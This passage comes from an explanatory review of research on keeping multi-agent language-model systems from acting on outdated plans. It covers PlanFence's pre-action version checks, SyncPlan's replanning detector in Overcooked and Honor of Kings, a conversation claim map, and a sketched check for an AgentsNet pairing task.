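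To find *F*, PlanFence relies on links that the application stores with every plan to the exact records the planner used. If the planner used a review that was based on version 3 of the requirement, PlanFence follows the links back through the review to version 3.

The whole procedure has three stages:

1. **Check.** Just before the action, PlanFence recovers *F*, notes *C* and asks each owner for *H*.
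2. **Replan.** If any versions differ, it fetches what has changed and asks for a replacement plan, which then goes through the same check.
3. **Block.** If the versions still differ after one replacement, PlanFence stops the action. It also does so if an owner doesn't answer, a link is missing or two links lead to different versions of the same input.

Optimistic validation in databases also compares versions, but it normally checks only what the acting process itself has read. Here, another agent did the reading. Chen and colleagues replayed 30 recorded decisions through an existing validator called S-Bus, which missed all 30 outdated plans when it had only the acting agent's reads. Its existing logic was enough to catch all 30 once it also had a record of the versions behind each plan.

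Developers have to list the inputs an action depends on, and PlanFence ignores changes to anything they leave out. Listing every record the planner saw is safer, but it can cause more replanning and blocked actions. Decisions can also be wrong when every version matches, as 2 of the 30 recorded decisions were in a control where no input changed.

### Thirty workflows without a check

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check, to see whether agents follow old plans even when they have new information. In each workflow, five agents based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B handled reservations, orders or software releases, and the requirement changed during the run.

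| Plan | Requirement the acting agent held | Action | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Current | Wrong | 15 |
| Old | Current | Correct | 10 |
| Old | Old | Wrong | 3 |
| Current | Current | Correct | 2 |

Of the 25 agents that had the current requirement and an old plan, 15 acted wrongly. Only 3 of the 30 agents had an old copy of the requirement, so checking for old copies would have missed most of the errors.

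The researchers originally planned to count agents with an old requirement and set a threshold of 15 runs, but they found 3. They defined the category that did have 15 runs only after seeing the results, so they present it as a reason for further tests, not as a confirmed finding.

In the main test, the researchers changed the requirement once in each of 30 live tasks, after the agents had planned but before they acted. Agents using PlanFence completed all 30 tasks, while agents that only refreshed their information completed none.

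That contrast looks more impressive than it is, because the agents without PlanFence received the new requirement only after choosing their action. They had no chance to get it right. A later experiment added a fairer comparison, in which the acting agent received the current requirement before it chose:

| Method | Correct main action | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh after choosing the action | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
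| Refresh before choosing the action | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| PlanFence | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

When the acting agent had the current requirement, it nearly always took the right action, even without a check on the plan. The tasks still failed because a second agent, the auditor, reviewed the outcome against the old requirement and changed the right action to a wrong one. PlanFence avoided this by passing the verified requirement to the auditor.

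Nobody tested what would happen if every agent, including the auditor, received the current requirement before acting. That simpler method might have done as well as PlanFence on these tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that news of a change has to reach every agent that can still act, but weaker evidence that software has to trace where each plan came from.

### When is a check cheaper than an announcement?

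Instead of checking before each action, an owner could announce every change to all the other agents. Chen and colleagues estimate the data each method sends per action:

announcing = *r* × (*N* − 1) × *a*

checking = *k* × *d* × *q*

Here *r* is the number of changes per action, *N* is the number of agents and *a* is the cost of one announcement to one agent. In the second formula, *k* is the number of times PlanFence runs its check for each action, *d* is the number of inputs and *q* is the cost of asking an owner about one input. Checking is cheaper when

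*r* > (*k* × *d* × *q*) / ((*N* − 1) × *a*)

Suppose five agents work together, each action has one input and needs one check, and a query uses twice the resources of an announcement. The threshold is 2/4 changes per action, so checking uses fewer resources than announcing if there is more than one change for every two actions. The threshold falls as the team grows, since each change needs more announcements, and rises as actions depend on more inputs.

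The researchers also measured both methods with five agents over a simulated mobile network, using delays recorded on AT&T's:

| Changes per action | Delay, announcing | Delay, checking | Data, announcing | Data, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

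At one change per action, checking already sent less data than announcing changes but caused a longer delay, because the agent has to wait for the owner's answer. Checking caused less delay only at four changes per action. The researchers suggest announcing changes if there is at most one per action and checking otherwise. At low rates of change, both delays are short compared with a typical model call, which took about 600 ms in the live tasks.

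Sending announcements in batches reduces overhead, but it lets actions go ahead on outdated plans, which the announcements are meant to prevent. At four changes per action, sending a batch every second step let 42 of 330 actions go ahead on outdated plans, and sending one every sixteenth step let 291 go ahead.

### Changes after the check

PlanFence confirms only that the versions matched when the owners answered. In one set of tests, inputs kept changing while agents worked. PlanFence approved 252 actions, and for one of them an input changed in the roughly 9 milliseconds between the owner's answer and the action taking effect. Only a hold on the input, like the one Ben's agent could place on the slot, would rule this out.

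Replanning leaves a much larger gap, because the requirement can change again while an agent is making the new plan. PlanFence then blocks the action, since it allows only one replacement. The paper doesn't give the expected numbers in this table. They come from the earlier formula for random changes, with *T* as the replanning time, so the chance of no change is e^(−*λT*):

| Replanning time | Changes per second | Expected completions out of 30 | Observed |
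|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 | 23 | 22 |
| 1 s | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 s | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 s | 0.25 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 s | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 s | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formula fits well, so a developer could use it to predict how often such a check will block. An agent that takes a minute to replan would succeed only about 37 percent of the time if its input changed once a minute on average. Blocking prevents a wrong action but leaves the work undone. Changes to unrelated records did no harm. Agents completed all 30 tasks when replanning took two seconds and unrelated records changed twice per second.

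Some of the blocked actions may have been right. The requirement in these tests alternated between two states, so two quick changes would have returned it to its earlier state with a new version number. PlanFence would also have stopped Ada's agent from booking the room if Ben's client had arrived and left by noon, at least until the agent made a new plan.

### Waiting for a condition, and replanning when it matters

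PlanFence requests a new plan whenever a listed input has a new version. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small detector trained to estimate whether a change matters. In this system, one language model writes a list of steps for every agent in a game, and ordinary software carries out the steps.

The lists can include wait conditions, which make an agent wait until another agent has started or finished a particular step, or until something in the game reaches a particular state, such as a pot of soup being ready. Only the waiting agent pauses. If waiting causes a deadlock, the software detects it and prompts the model for a new plan.

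A wait condition could have prevented part of Kyle and Dorothy's problem. If Kyle's list had read "wait until Timothy confirms, then turn Dorothy down", Kyle would never have sent its refusal. But the software moves on once a condition is met and doesn't test it again. If Ada's agent had waited for Ben to be free on Thursday, the condition would have been met at 9:00, and nothing would have stopped the booking at 14:00.

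The detector is there to catch changes of this kind. It looks at which players and objects the remaining steps mention, what state they are in and how that state has changed over the last three frames of the game. If it puts the probability that the plan needs replacing above 0.7, the software asks for a new one. You and colleagues measured how often agents completed their task with and without the detector:

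| Game | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, no unexpected events | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Overcooked, with unexpected events | 82.3% | 94.1% |
| Honor of Kings | 71.4% | 86.3% |

In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup, and the unexpected events included a cook dropping an onion. The gain there is less certain than the percentages suggest, because they match 14 and 16 successes in 17 runs. An earlier version of the planner, with less training, gained 7 points from the detector and had smaller margins of error. Honor of Kings is a battle game between two teams of five, where opponents constantly create surprises. The margins of error there are also wide, at 8 points without the detector and 5 with it.

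Replanning at short, fixed intervals was not an adequate substitute. It lowered the success rate in Overcooked with unexpected events to 23.5 percent, which the researchers attribute to new plans disrupting half-finished ones. In Honor of Kings, the success rate with this approach was 73 to 77 percent. An agent that kept reopening every agreement in a conversation might also disrupt unfinished work.

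The detector caught 99 percent of the changes that should have led to a new plan, and about 27 percent of its alarms were false. Unlike Ada's agent, it could see the current state of everything the plan mentioned. The agents in these games also didn't talk to one another, so the study doesn't show whether a detector could recognize an outdated statement in a chat.

### Agreements without version numbers

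A pre-action check suits Ada and Ben's case fairly well because Ben's availability is recorded in a calendar. The harness could link the 9:00 message to the version of Ben's Thursday calendar that his agent had read, then check the calendar for changes before the booking at 14:00. But many agreements exist only in chat messages, with no record like Ben's calendar to check.

In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to build a record from the conversation itself. A language model labels each statement by what it does, such as reporting an observation, proposing an explanation or withdrawing an earlier claim. An ordinary program then tracks which claims depend on which others and which still stand. A new statement passes the check only if everything it depends on still stands.

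In one scripted example, a team chooses a software library partly because nobody has confirmed that users will need long documents. If that assumption changes, the program flags the choice of library but not an unrelated decision about access rights. Finding the affected decisions takes less than a millionth of a second even after 2,000 turns, though the language model has to label every statement first.

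The researchers tested the system on questions about 20 long conversations, with five models writing the answers. They compared it with a system that simply retrieves relevant passages:

| Evidence for the answer | Retrieval | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| All premises still stand | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| At least one premise was later revised | 0.202 | 0.249 |

The map helped when a premise was outdated and made no clear difference otherwise. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the five models. The scores are still low, however, and a wrong answer about a conversation is easier to undo than a mistaken room booking.

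The map's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In a scripted 13-turn discussion among three engineers, the best model labeled 63 percent of the turns exactly right. On the four turns where a claim gained or lost support or a new idea entered the discussion, no model got more than half exactly right. The test used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

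The rules can also miss indirect corrections. They treat an explicit contradiction as a revision, but they record an implied new value as one more observation, so the old claim can still count as valid. For example, "Ben is no longer free on Thursday" would remove the basis for Ada's booking, but "Ben is seeing the client on Thursday afternoon" might not.

This kind of check finds nothing in a silent conversation. The map tests whether a statement fits the conversation, and here the conversation was out of date. Nobody withdrew Dorothy's refusal, so Kyle's "None" would have passed as well supported.

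### A check for Kyle and Dorothy

To catch Kyle's mistake, the harness would need information from outside Kyle's conversation. AgentsNet doesn't provide this, but a designer could add it. The following sketch is untested.

Every agent would have a status record that only that agent could change, with a version number. The status would be "free", "waiting for" a named neighbor or "paired with" one. Each message about availability would include the version number of the status it reports, so Dorothy's refusal might read "waiting for Rachel, version 2".

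Agents would have to submit their status with their messages in every round. Otherwise Dorothy's record might have stayed at version 2, and the check would have found matching versions and let "None" through.

The harness would also need information about what each answer depends on. In this task, the rules determine that. Kyle's "None" depends on the status records of all four neighbors, but if Kyle named Dorothy, the answer would depend only on Dorothy's record. In most conversations, nobody has written down such rules.

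The harness should also test whether each neighbor's recorded status is "paired", because comparing versions wouldn't catch an agent that mistakes an intention for a fact. Suppose Dorothy was still waiting for Rachel at the end. Kyle would have the current version of Dorothy's status, but "waiting for Rachel" doesn't mean "paired", so "None" would still be unjustified.

Kyle would then need a chance to act on the result, so the harness could ask for a draft answer before round 4. When Kyle submitted "None", the harness would reply that Dorothy is free. Kyle could then propose in round 4 and read Dorothy's acceptance after round 5.

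If the check had to wait until the end, the two agents could invalidate each other's answers by replanning at the same time, because each answer depends on the other agent's status. With only one replacement allowed, the harness might then block both. It could avoid this by taking answers in a fixed order, much as CoAgent ranks its agents. Dorothy would answer first and name Kyle. Kyle's check would then show this, and Kyle could name Dorothy in return.

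With eight agents, all this would add little overhead. But it would turn AgentsNet into a different test, because the status records would let the harness see the whole network, and an ordinary program could then work out the pairs without asking the agents.
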